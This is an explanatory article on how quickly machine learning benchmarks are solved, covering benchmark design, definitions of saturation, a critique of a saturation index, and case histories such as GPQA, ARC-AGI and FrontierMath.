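# How Quickly New Machine Learning Benchmarks Are Solved, and Why

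## How a benchmark challenge is set and attacked

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track the best results over time. Pattern recognition researchers began sharing test data in the late 1950s, and since the late 1980s competition on shared tests has been the field's main way of deciding whether one method beats another. Some benchmarks stayed useful for a decade. The host of a podcast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress and builds its own benchmarks, said that most new ones stay useful for months and very good ones for a year or two. How quickly a benchmark is solved depends partly on what goes into it and who has reason to work on it.

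### The parts of a benchmark

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009, consists of problems such as identifying a small brown-and-white dog as a Blenheim spaniel rather than a Welsh springer spaniel. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems recalls companies competing fiercely over such distinctions.

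*Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed standard format for describing AI tests, lists how ImageNet is divided. About 1.2 million labelled photographs are training data, which anyone may use in any way to build a system. Another 50,000 are for checking systems during development. The last 100,000 are the test set, which is used to score systems. The organisers keep the test labels on a server, so a team submits its guesses and receives a score. A test set is private if its makers withhold the problems or the answers. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that a benchmark normally keeps the same split between training and test data permanently, so everyone trains and tests on the same material.

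The metric is the scoring rule. ImageNet's usual metric is top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which a system's five guesses include the right label. A system shown a Blenheim spaniel still gets the point if it guesses Welsh springer first and Blenheim second. A leaderboard is a public table of systems ranked by score. The best score, or "state of the art", is the highest published result at a given date. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same problems under stated conditions. For ImageNet, the usual figure is 94.9%.

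A benchmark challenge also includes a harness, the software surrounding the model. The harness hardly mattered in 2012, when an image classifier took in pixels and put out labels. Anyone who gives the dog photograph to a present-day language model has to write an instruction, decide whether the model may zoom in or search the web, and set how many tries it gets. Two teams with the same model and different harnesses can report different scores. Small differences in scoring matter as well. In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), Douwe Kiela and colleagues at Contextual AI point to leaderboards that supposedly reported the same thing but ranked language models quite differently.

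Formally, a score is an average. For a system $f$ and a test set of $n$ problems $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$, the empirical error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where, in the simplest case, $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and accuracy is one minus the error. Researchers care less about these particular photographs than about the expected error, the average over all the photographs of the same kind that they might have drawn. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify the step from one to the other. The test problems must be independent of the system (nobody trained on them), they must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. "Enough" depends on how fine a difference one wants to see. For a system that is right 90% of the time,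 the standard error is 3 percentage points on 100 problems and about 0.1 on 100,000. And all three conditions together only support a claim about more photographs like these. The claim that computers have become good at recognising things in general needs further assumptions.

Companies train language models on large parts of the internet, so a new benchmark now often consists of only a test set, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model's training data included the test problems (researchers call this contamination).

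### From first idea to retirement

Benchmark makers usually start with a task that people want AI systems to do and that current systems fail at. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, considers a useful task suitable for a benchmark if half a day's honest effort does not get a system to perform it. His colleague Tom Adamczewski looks for tasks whose difficulty he can increase almost without limit. For MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, he chose rebuilding existing software. The AI system gets a program's documentation and a compiled copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write new code that behaves identically. The original programs range from trivial utilities to software with around 100,000 lines of code.

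Someone then has to write the problems. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, experts reviewed and tried out one another's questions, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard even for physicists. This took a lot of effort, and Burnham thinks it is one reason the benchmark lasted about two years.

Makers test current models on a benchmark while they are still writing it. Burnham recommends releasing a few of the harder problems early as a test, because a benchmark that takes six months to build can be obsolete by the time it is ready. This nearly happened to MirrorCode. Adamczewski had meant it to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks while he was still working on it. When he recorded the podcast, the hardest task they had definitely solved was a converter for a text format, about 16,000 lines in the original. He estimated that an unaided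 engineer would need several weeks for it, but stressed that this was only a guess. Models had not yet finished the largest programs, but he suspected that they might only need a bigger computing budget.

Publication normally comes with a visible gap, a low first score beside a high human one. Kiela and colleagues turn this gap into a common scale. With $S$ for the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark, $H$ for the human score and $X$ for a later result, they compute

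$$\frac{X - H}{|S - H|}$$

so that every benchmark starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a system equals people. If the first system scored 40% and people 90%, a later score of 65% comes out at −0.5. The scale lets one draw very different tests on a single chart, but it inherits whatever the makers did at the start: if they tried only weak systems, the gap looks wider and the climb that follows looks faster. Nor does everyone think a gap essential. In Burnham's view even a benchmark that models solve on the day of release is useful, since it puts numbers on what had been a vague impression of progress.

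After a benchmark is published, other teams run their own models on it, rewrite the instructions, add tools and allow more attempts. What happens next depends largely on whether AI companies adopt the benchmark, and many are never adopted. Those that are adopted appear in the tables of scores that companies publish when they announce new models. One is MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. According to Hardt, chief executives now quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders.

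Researchers mostly retire benchmarks informally. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) sorts benchmarks year by year into four classes: new, established with a new best score, established without one, and disbanded, meaning that nobody reported a result from that year on. The last class is certain only in hindsight, because a benchmark can look disbanded simply because the data end. Some benchmarks stay in use for a very long time, such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s that still has a leaderboard. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that current methods get about 99.87% of its digits right. MNIST is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. When a benchmark saturates, somebody usually builds a harder successor, as when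 SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

### The common task method

Shared tests with an outside scorer became standard because of a funding problem. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a good part of a visual system over one summer. Researchers kept failing to deliver on promises of that scale, funders cut their budgets, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did not know how to tell whether the work it paid for was making progress. In a 2011 abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that since 1987 DARPA had organised most of its speech and language research around formal, quantitative evaluation on "common tasks", originally to guard against fraud.

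*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for an early round of speech recognition tests entered by Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN. About half of the recorded speech was for training. From the rest, the National Bureau of Standards chose 100 sentences to test systems that had to work with any speaker and another 100 to test systems that could adapt to one. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none, and sentences that a system failed to process stayed in the denominator. The rules specified that "Hong Kong" counted as one word and "Bering Strait" as two. They also barred entrants from tuning their systems on the test sentences.

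The round was less strict than the method's later reputation suggests. Each entrant could use its own scoring software. Pallett also allowed so many exceptions to the ban on reusing test sentences, such as for comparing grammars or algorithms, that he expected them to limit the material's future use.

Each part of this guard against fraud should also make research faster. Shared data save newcomers the expense of collecting their own. They also make results comparable, because a difference in score cannot come from one group having recorded clearer speakers. With an agreed metric, a researcher knows after a single run whether a change helped and can go on to the next, and nobody has to argue again about what "better" means. Because a neutral scorer keeps the answers hidden, researchers can build on a rival's results without checking them first. Liberman thought the most important effects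 might be lower barriers to entry and faster communication between researchers.

He saw error rates fall by a roughly fixed percentage each year, toward a floor that depended on the task and the quality of the data. At an illustrative rate of 20% a year, an error rate would take about seven years to fall from 50% to 10%.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of recent AI research to "frictionless reproducibility", which combines shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and challenges with a metric and a leaderboard. "Frictionless" means that a researcher can access all of these immediately, ideally with one line of code. Donoho's account adds shared code to DARPA's method. Researchers can start from the current best system instead of rebuilding it from a description, and can be running a modified version within minutes.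 When someone achieves a new best score, everyone else can copy that system and tinker with it in turn.

Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and a challenge all matter by describing what happens when each is missing. With data and code but no challenge, researchers explore and publish, but no single score attracts many of them to the same problem. Clinical research often lacks shared data because only a few accredited people can see patients' records. When entrants keep their code private, as in some DARPA contests, the others learn who won but not how, and cannot rule out that the winning method was just a collection of lucky adjustments.

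Donoho's argument is convincing as an account of how a research community can speed up, but it claims too much as an explanation of AI progress as a whole. He maintains that much the same advances could have come without deep learning, with other methods "cast in the starring roles". But his evidence is a comparison of fields that differ in many other ways, and he also says that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began. His example of protein structure prediction fits his argument poorly too. That field had a regular public contest from 1994 and improved gradually, then jumped when the company DeepMind entered with what he calls "overwhelming computational resources". Some leading AI companies also keep their methods secret, so part of today's competition resembles the contests without shared code that he considers inferior. New benchmarks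 are still solved within months, so open code may help a great deal without being necessary.

### Four kinds of challenge

ImageNet, MMLU and GPQA are static tests, meaning that their problems stay the same. Researchers can therefore compare this year's score with one from three years ago, and anyone can join at any time. The drawback is that everyone can keep working on the same problems. Hardt writes that statistical theory called for locking the test set in a vault, but researchers put it on the internet instead. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes.

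A prize competition has a deadline and a winner. The best known is the Netflix contest, which offered $1 million for better predictions of what Netflix users would like and ended in 2009. The company Kaggle has since organised hundreds of others. Typically, entrants see their standing on a public leaderboard during the contest, but the final result depends on a second test set that they could not tune against.

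In a regularly refreshed test, the organisers keep the task and replace the problems. In CASP, the protein contest, entrants receive new protein sequences roughly every two years and have to predict the proteins' three-dimensional shapes. On Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and others introduced in 2021, people write problems that defeat the current best model, researchers train a new model with those problems included, and the cycle repeats. The test should get harder as models improve, but the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds. Scores are also harder to compare over time, since a higher score this year may only mean that the problems were easier.

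The fourth kind is a list of unsolved problems, such as the mathematics questions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems. Because there is no answer key, each contributor writes a program that checks proposed solutions, which limits the list to problems whose solutions a computer can verify. The human baseline is zero because the list includes only unsolved problems, and solving even one is a new mathematical result. Burnham says that the bottleneck is thinking of suitable problems, and that AI systems are not much help with this.

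### Who takes part, and what they gain

For academics the reward is mainly publication and reputation. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase from Hardt, call it the "iron rule" of machine learning that a new method has to beat the best score on a relevant benchmark. DARPA also sometimes gave the winners of its challenges further research grants and contracts. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind received a Nobel Prize for protein prediction models that had far outperformed all earlier methods at CASP.

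Companies have the most to spend and, by now, probably the most to gain, since a high score advertises them to customers and investors. They have often worked with universities. Ott and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 popular benchmarks in which long-term collaborations, mostly between American or Asian universities and firms such as Google and Facebook, dominated the best scores. People also compete because they enjoy it. Liberman noticed in the early contests that participants fell into a loop of adjusting, submitting and trying again, and Donoho thinks that global leaderboards greatly increased participants' energy.

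Benchmark makers have their own incentive to keep building tests. Adamczewski argues that if models had saturated every existing benchmark, the one team with a test that could still distinguish between them would have something very valuable. He expects people to keep paying for harder tests even as they become more expensive to build.

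## What counts as solving a benchmark

How long a benchmark takes to solve depends on the definition of "solved". People call a benchmark solved when the best system matches a human baseline, when its score passes a fixed mark such as 80%, when its score reaches the ceiling (the highest score the benchmark allows in practice), or when the best systems' scores are too close to rank them. These events can happen a year or more apart on a single benchmark, so two people can correctly report different times to solution from the same scores.

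### Human baselines and fixed thresholds

A human baseline makes a benchmark score easier to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, expresses each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. By this measure, AI systems have matched or passed people on ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU. This percentage is different from the share of problems solved, but the two are easy to confuse. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Stanford HAI reports "close to 100%" for 2025. That is presumably a percentage of the human baseline, since the top score on the leaderboard in February 2026 was 76.8%.

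A bigger difficulty is that the human score depends on who took the test and under what conditions. On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of very long documents, experts with a 15-minute limit scored 53.7% and the best model 57.7%, according to Stanford HAI. By the human criterion that benchmark is solved, although the model still gets more than 40% of answers wrong and the experts might well have scored higher with more time. For MMMU, a set of college-level questions about diagrams, charts and tables, the baseline is the best human expert's score of 88.6%. The top model in February 2026 was 0.4 points below that. Models presumably passed the average expert earlier.

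A fixed threshold such as 80% avoids these problems. It needs no human test-takers, and anyone with a list of dated scores can apply it to hundreds of benchmarks. But the same score can reflect different levels of knowledge. On a test with four options per question, a system that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80%, while on a free-response test it has to know 80%. And if faulty problems limit the highest possible score to 75%, no system can solve the benchmark by this definition.

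Chance also makes threshold dates too early. On a test of 198 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. A system whose true accuracy is 77% would score above 80% on roughly one in six tests of that size. When dozens of systems are nearing 80%, the first to cross it quite likely did so by luck. The date also depends on whose results count. Epoch AI compares the scores companies report for their own models with its own runs under standard conditions, and someone who accepts only independent runs may get a later date.

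### Saturation and stagnation

Reaching the ceiling requires a higher score than any other criterion, because nearly all the remaining errors then come from the test and not from the system. It is also the hardest criterion to assign a date to, because the ceiling is usually unknown until somebody rechecks the problems that the best systems fail.

People who use benchmarks to compare systems care more about whether the scores still distinguish those systems. A benchmark can lose this ability well before systems reach the ceiling, or keep it long after they have passed people. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves human baselines out of its definition of saturation, adding that they are often missing or inconsistently measured. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the ceiling. If the scores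 are alike but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

The distinction matters for predicting progress because scores on a saturated benchmark have almost no room to rise, while scores on a stagnated one may climb again once someone finds a better method. In slides for the same paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that can end after a breakthrough. In that benchmark, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

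### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues express the comparison of top models as a number between 0 and 1 for each of 60 text benchmarks. They use the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, both as fractions. They chose five because most of these benchmarks have results for about five to seven recent, highly capable models, and a longer list would include weaker ones.

The first step is to estimate how much a score could vary by chance. For a test with $n$ problems they use

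$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

This is the ordinary standard error of a proportion, except that the square root of the number of problems takes the place of the number itself. A test with 400 problems counts as if it had 20, and one with 10,000 as if it had 100. The next step combines the errors of the two scores into a standard error for the difference between them, and divides the difference by it:

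$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{SE(s_1)^2 + SE(s_5)^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}$$

$R$ is the normalised spread, a ratio of signal to noise. If $R$ is 2, the gap between first and fifth place is twice as large as its standard error. Finally,

$$S = \exp(-R^2)$$

so the index is 1 if the five models tie and falls toward 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low, those from 0.01 to 0.3 low, from 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, from 0.7 to 0.9 high, and from 0.9 upward very high.

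Suppose a benchmark has 400 problems, the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90%. The effective size is 20 and the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06 + 0.90 \times 0.10}{20}} \approx 0.086$$

The gap of 0.04 is a little under half the standard error, so $R$ is about 0.47 and the index is about 0.80, which is high. With all 400 problems in the denominator, the standard error shrinks to about 0.019, $R$ rises to about 2.1 and the index drops to about 0.01, which is low. The same five scores can therefore indicate either a benchmark near the end of its useful life or one that still separates models fairly well, depending only on an exponent.

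Akhtar and colleagues justify the exponent of 0.5 by noting that their benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to several hundred thousand. With $n$ itself, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. This argument has some merit, since scores also vary with the harness, and adding problems does not remove that variation. Using $n$ can also give odd results. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%, and the published index is 0.92. With $n$ it would be about 0.14, or "low", although the best model misses only four problems.

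But the exponent is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it can make the formula overstate noise. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, has an index of 0.22, and Akhtar and colleagues describe the gap of 11.4 points between its first and fifth models as substantial separation. Yet with the reduced sample size, $R$ is only 1.23, below the 1.96 that their own test requires for a statistical difference at the 95% level. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, but all the systems answer the same problems and tend to fail the same ones, so real differences are easier to detect than the formula implies.

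Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affect the results. When they changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. With an exponent of 0, which ignores test size, 23.3% stayed in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% in the same bin. They stress that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring bin, though the example above moves from high to low, skipping "moderate". The ranking therefore seems dependable, and the paper's results on what predicts saturation (mainly a benchmark's age and number of problems) may rest partly on it. The labels are much less dependable, and so is the headline count of 29 benchmarks out of 60 with high or very high saturation.

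The index has a second problem that no choice of exponent can fix. It measures only the spread of scores, so it covers just the first of the two conditions in the definition of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score achieved so far in place of the ceiling, and the best model always matches this substitute, whether it scores 99% or 39%.

The height of the scores does affect the index slightly, in the wrong direction. Standard errors are largest around 50%, so the same gap between scores counts for less there. With 400 problems, the index is about 0.94 for scores of 54% and 50%, but 0.80 for 94% and 90%, even though nearly half the problems are unsolved in the first case. This happens in practice with LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions. Its index is 0.99, the highest of the five cases that Akhtar and colleagues work through, but its best scores are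 around 79%. They describe this as stagnation.

Scores that cluster at 79% may also be at a real ceiling. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a maximum reliability, equal to the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. The maximum is 1 for a sum, because the input determines the answer. It is lower for a request to write a moving story, because readers disagree about what is moving and no model can know which reader will judge it. Majumdar applied this index to several kinds of benchmark. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks also had a high index, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit an ordinary plateau that ends when future models write better.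 Telling the two apart would require checking, for individual problems, whether a better answer was possible.

### When was GPQA solved?

GPQA, a science test from November 2023, is useful for comparing the criteria because its makers collected so much data on human performance. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option questions meant to be "Google-proof", or too hard to answer with a web search alone. Other experts in the same field and highly skilled outsiders then tested the questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average, but were right only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that the questions take an expert 5 to 190 minutes each, based on the experts' own reports.

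*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists three nested versions of GPQA: an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448, and a 198-question subset called Diamond. Diamond contains the questions that both experts who tried them answered correctly and most non-experts did not. AI companies usually report Diamond scores.

The expert baseline depends on the version of the benchmark and on how errors are counted. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, experts scored 65% on the main set, or 74% after discounting errors that they identified in retrospect. For Diamond, Stanford HAI uses 81.2%. *USA*, the testing company Artificial Analysis and many others nevertheless compare models' Diamond scores with the 65%. This makes the models look better relative to experts than they are, because Diamond keeps the questions that experts got right, so experts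 score higher on it. On Stanford HAI's scale, the best score of 2025, 93%, is 115% of the Diamond baseline but 143% of the main set's 65%.

The 81.2% baseline is also too high, because questions were selected for Diamond based on whether these same experts answered them correctly. Taken literally, the selection rule would put the experts at 100%, so the actual selection was probably looser than the usual summaries suggest. Each expert also answered questions only in their own field, while a model has to answer all of them, so the baseline represents a team of specialists. A single scientist would probably do much worse outside their own field, given that outsiders scored 34%.

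The table gives the approximate date of solution for Diamond under each criterion.

| Criterion | Mark | When a system met it | Time from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, larger set | 65% or 74% | Late 2024 at the latest | About a year or less |
| Fixed threshold | 80% | Late 2024 at the latest | About a year or less |
| Experts, Diamond | 81.2% | Late 2024 | About a year |
| Best systems no longer separable | None agreed | Winter of 2025 | About two years |
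| Ceiling | Perhaps 95% | During 2026 | Over two years |

When the benchmark was published, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%. Burnham of Epoch AI recalls a big jump in scores around the time of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering), which came out as a preview in September 2024. Models probably passed 65%, and possibly 74%, at about that time. Stanford HAI names o1's successor, o3, as the first model to beat the Diamond baseline, with 87.7% in late 2024. The 80% threshold and the stricter human baseline of 81.2% happen to be so close that they give almost the same date here.

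There is no single date for loss of separation. Burnham thinks that GPQA was not really saturated until the winter of 2025, but the saturation index would have been high sooner. The top five Diamond scores in the table of Akhtar and colleagues, whose newest models are from about September 2025, range from 82.9% to 87.7%. With 198 questions, this gives an index of 0.88, or "high". (Their table lists 564 questions for Diamond, which would make it 0.80.) But scores could still rise. The *GPQA Diamond* page on There's AI For That, which collects scores that companies report for their own models, lists one of 93.2% in December 2025. In terms of saturation and stagnation, GPQA had only stagnated that autumn, and briefly, but this could not have been known from the index alone.

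By September 2026 there was much less doubt that *GPQA Diamond* was saturated. The top five scores on Vals AI's leaderboard ranged from 93.94% to 95.45%, a difference of three questions, and three of the five models were Google's. The index for these scores is 0.97. If the denominator included all 198 questions, it would be only 0.64, or "moderate". Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Epoch AI also considers GPQA clearly saturated.

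The date when models reached the ceiling is the least certain. LabIndex, a secondary source, reports that Epoch AI estimates the ceiling at about 95%, because 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 94.3% in Google's own test and 95.45% in Vals AI's. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, at 96.3%, which is above the estimated ceiling. The estimate may be slightly too low, or the model may pick the expected answer to some faulty questions by luck, which should happen about a quarter of the time with four options.

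### Solving a test and mastering a task

None of these criteria shows whether a system has mastered the skill the benchmark is named after. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation neutral in itself. If a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined ability, top models that all score near the maximum may have mastered it. But if the test is too small or too coarse, models may get similar scores while differing in ways that matter to users. Two models that each answer 189 of the 198 Diamond questions correctly could miss nine entirely different questions, perhaps all in chemistry for one model and all in physics for the other.

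Burnham defends a narrow reading of GPQA scores. Barring outright cheating, such as training on the test questions, he is confident that a model with a high Diamond score can answer other self-contained, graduate-level questions that are hard enough to need an expert. He thinks the benchmark was never going to show how much this helps a working scientist. This seems right, and even the narrow reading has limits, since the model chooses among four given answers and a scientist usually has to come up with the answer.

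Adamczewski takes the gap between scores and effects more seriously. He said on Epoch AI's podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI systems would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than he saw when models scored 50%. He says this is partly his own fault for expecting too much, but he also suspects that the complexity of long, real-world tasks is inherently difficult to capture in anything that can be scored.

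## How long benchmarks have lasted

Systems took well over a decade to match people on the famous machine learning tests of the 1990s, but only about a year on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests from 2018. The best-known benchmarks published since then have mostly lasted one to two years, so most of the drop in how long benchmarks last seems to have happened before the current generation of language models.

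The table covers ten benchmarks. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared the first five on the scale from −1 (the first published system) to 0 (the human baseline), and the table uses the same scale for them. Launch years and durations for these five are approximate. The other rows give percentages.

| Benchmark | Launch | Early score | Latest score | Criterion met | Time taken |
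|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1998 | −1 | About 0 | Human baseline | Well over a decade |
| Switchboard (telephone speech) | 1990s | −1 | About 0 | Human baseline | About two decades |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2009 | −1 | Above 0 | Human baseline | About six years |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 2016 | −1 | Above 0 | Human baseline | Under two years |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 2018 | −1 | Above 0 | Human baseline | About a year |
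| GPQA Diamond (science) | November 2023 | 39% | 96.3% | Human baseline | About a year |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | January 2025 | 13.4% | 61.4% | None | Unsolved after about 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | March 2025 | 3.0% | 95.8% | 80% threshold | Under 15 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% | Saturation | About 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games), Standard harness | March 2026 | 0.43% | 62.7% | None | Unsolved after five months |

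### From decades to about a year

Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models used to take decades to outperform people on a benchmark and now routinely did so within a few years. The 2018 paper introducing GLUE described solving the benchmark as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", which train a model on one task and reuse it on another. Models saturated GLUE within a year.

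The word "decades" is based on very few cases, though. Of the benchmarks in the table, only MNIST and Switchboard took anywhere near that long, and ImageNet took about six years. MNIST and Switchboard also date from a time when computing power was far lower, which alone may explain much of the difference.

GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, came out in May 2019, and the first systems passed its human baseline about 20 months later, in January 2021. When Contextual AI updated the chart with newer language benchmarks in 2023, it wrote that SuperGLUE had saturated even faster than GLUE. This is wrong if "saturated" means passing the human baseline. It fits early progress better, since models closed most of the gap to that baseline within months.

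After SuperGLUE the curves became slightly less steep. Contextual AI mentions that around then benchmark makers responded with much harder tests, and researchers changed how they ran them. On GLUE, a team would train its system on the benchmark's own training data before scoring it. After OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, researchers increasingly tested models without this training, giving them only a handful of examples or none. Models had still basically solved HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, by 2023. BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from a larger collection, was the only benchmark on the new chart with a relatively wide gap left. The chart therefore includes a period in which benchmarks started to last a little longer, although people often use it to show that progress is accelerating.

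### Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so early scores were low by design. Stanford HAI reports in its annual survey that the best models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year, and cites this as evidence that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". But after about 20 months, the best score was only 61.4%. Elsewhere in the survey, Stanford HAI says that harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years", which better matches how long benchmarks have lasted.

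Leading models solved ARC-AGI-2 much faster. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series, launched it in March 2025, and an early best score was 3.0%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. By then, the five highest scores were within two points of each other. Two models from October 2026 scored much lower, with a small NVIDIA model at 1.9% and the first model from the company Reflection at 23.5%.

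FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The two scores therefore come from somewhat different problems, though a few corrections could hardly account for such a large rise. The tier lasted fourteen months, near the lower end of the "one or two years" that the host of Epoch AI's podcast gave for FrontierMath.

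ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal, and the score depends partly on how few actions this takes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and applies to the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

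ARC Prize's results list several models from October and November 2026 with scores above 97%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that ARC-AGI-3 results can come from either harness, but the results table does not label which one was used. The 62.7% is therefore the latest score clearly from the Standard harness, and later models may well have beaten it.

### Progress curves for thousands of benchmarks

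Ten well-known benchmarks are a small sample. Ott and colleagues tried to map all of computer vision and language processing using Papers With Code, a public repository of benchmark results. They collected 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks, with results from 2008 to mid-2021. About two-thirds of the benchmarks were for vision.

Most of these benchmarks have hardly any history. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more different dates.

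Comparing the rest was difficult because they used so many different metrics. Even plain accuracy is hard to compare across tests, because they differ in their ceilings and in what a guessing system would score. Ideally, researchers would work out a realistic minimum and maximum for each benchmark by hand, but this was not feasible for thousands of them. Ott and colleagues instead used each benchmark's own first and last best scores. With $A$ for the first result, $M$ for the last best score and $R_i$ for the $i$-th best score in between, the relative improvement at each step is

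$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}, \qquad i > 1$$

Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 50% to 56%, then 65%, then 70%. The total gain is 20 points, so the three steps, each divided by that total, count as 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. They always add up to 1. This method works for any metric and needs no human baseline, but it doesn't show how much of the benchmark remains unsolved. A benchmark where scores rose from 20% to 25% before researchers lost interest gets the same total as one where they rose from 20% to 99%.

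To find typical shapes, Ott and colleagues kept only the curves with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since a benchmark with several metrics has several curves. They then used a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar curves together:

| Shape | Curves | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
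| Early plateau | 378 | 35% | UCF101, recognising actions in video |
| Long flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS, classifying protein structures |

The number of groups, three, probably reflects the user's choice more than a pattern in the data, because users of a self-organising map normally set it themselves. The share of curves in each group is more informative. More than a fifth of the curves stayed nearly flat for a long time and then jumped, so a plateau is weak evidence that progress on a benchmark has ended.

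The curves alone do not show whether a plateau means saturation, a lack of new ideas or a loss of interest among researchers. Their shapes also reveal little about how many years benchmarks last. Ott and colleagues describe rescaling the curves to a common length and height, which can make a benchmark that levelled off within 18 months look the same as one that took eight years. Their best-known conclusion, that a large fraction of benchmarks "quickly trends towards near-saturation", is therefore mainly about the shape of the curves.

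In their yearly maps, fast turnover was more typical of language processing than of AI in general. Researchers created new language benchmarks fastest between 2015 and 2018, and the largest relative gains clustered around 2018 and 2019. From 2019 onwards, many language benchmarks had no new best score, and this was not limited to one kind of task. In vision, teams were still setting many new best scores in 2021 on tasks with benchmarks from the early 2010s, such as image classification.

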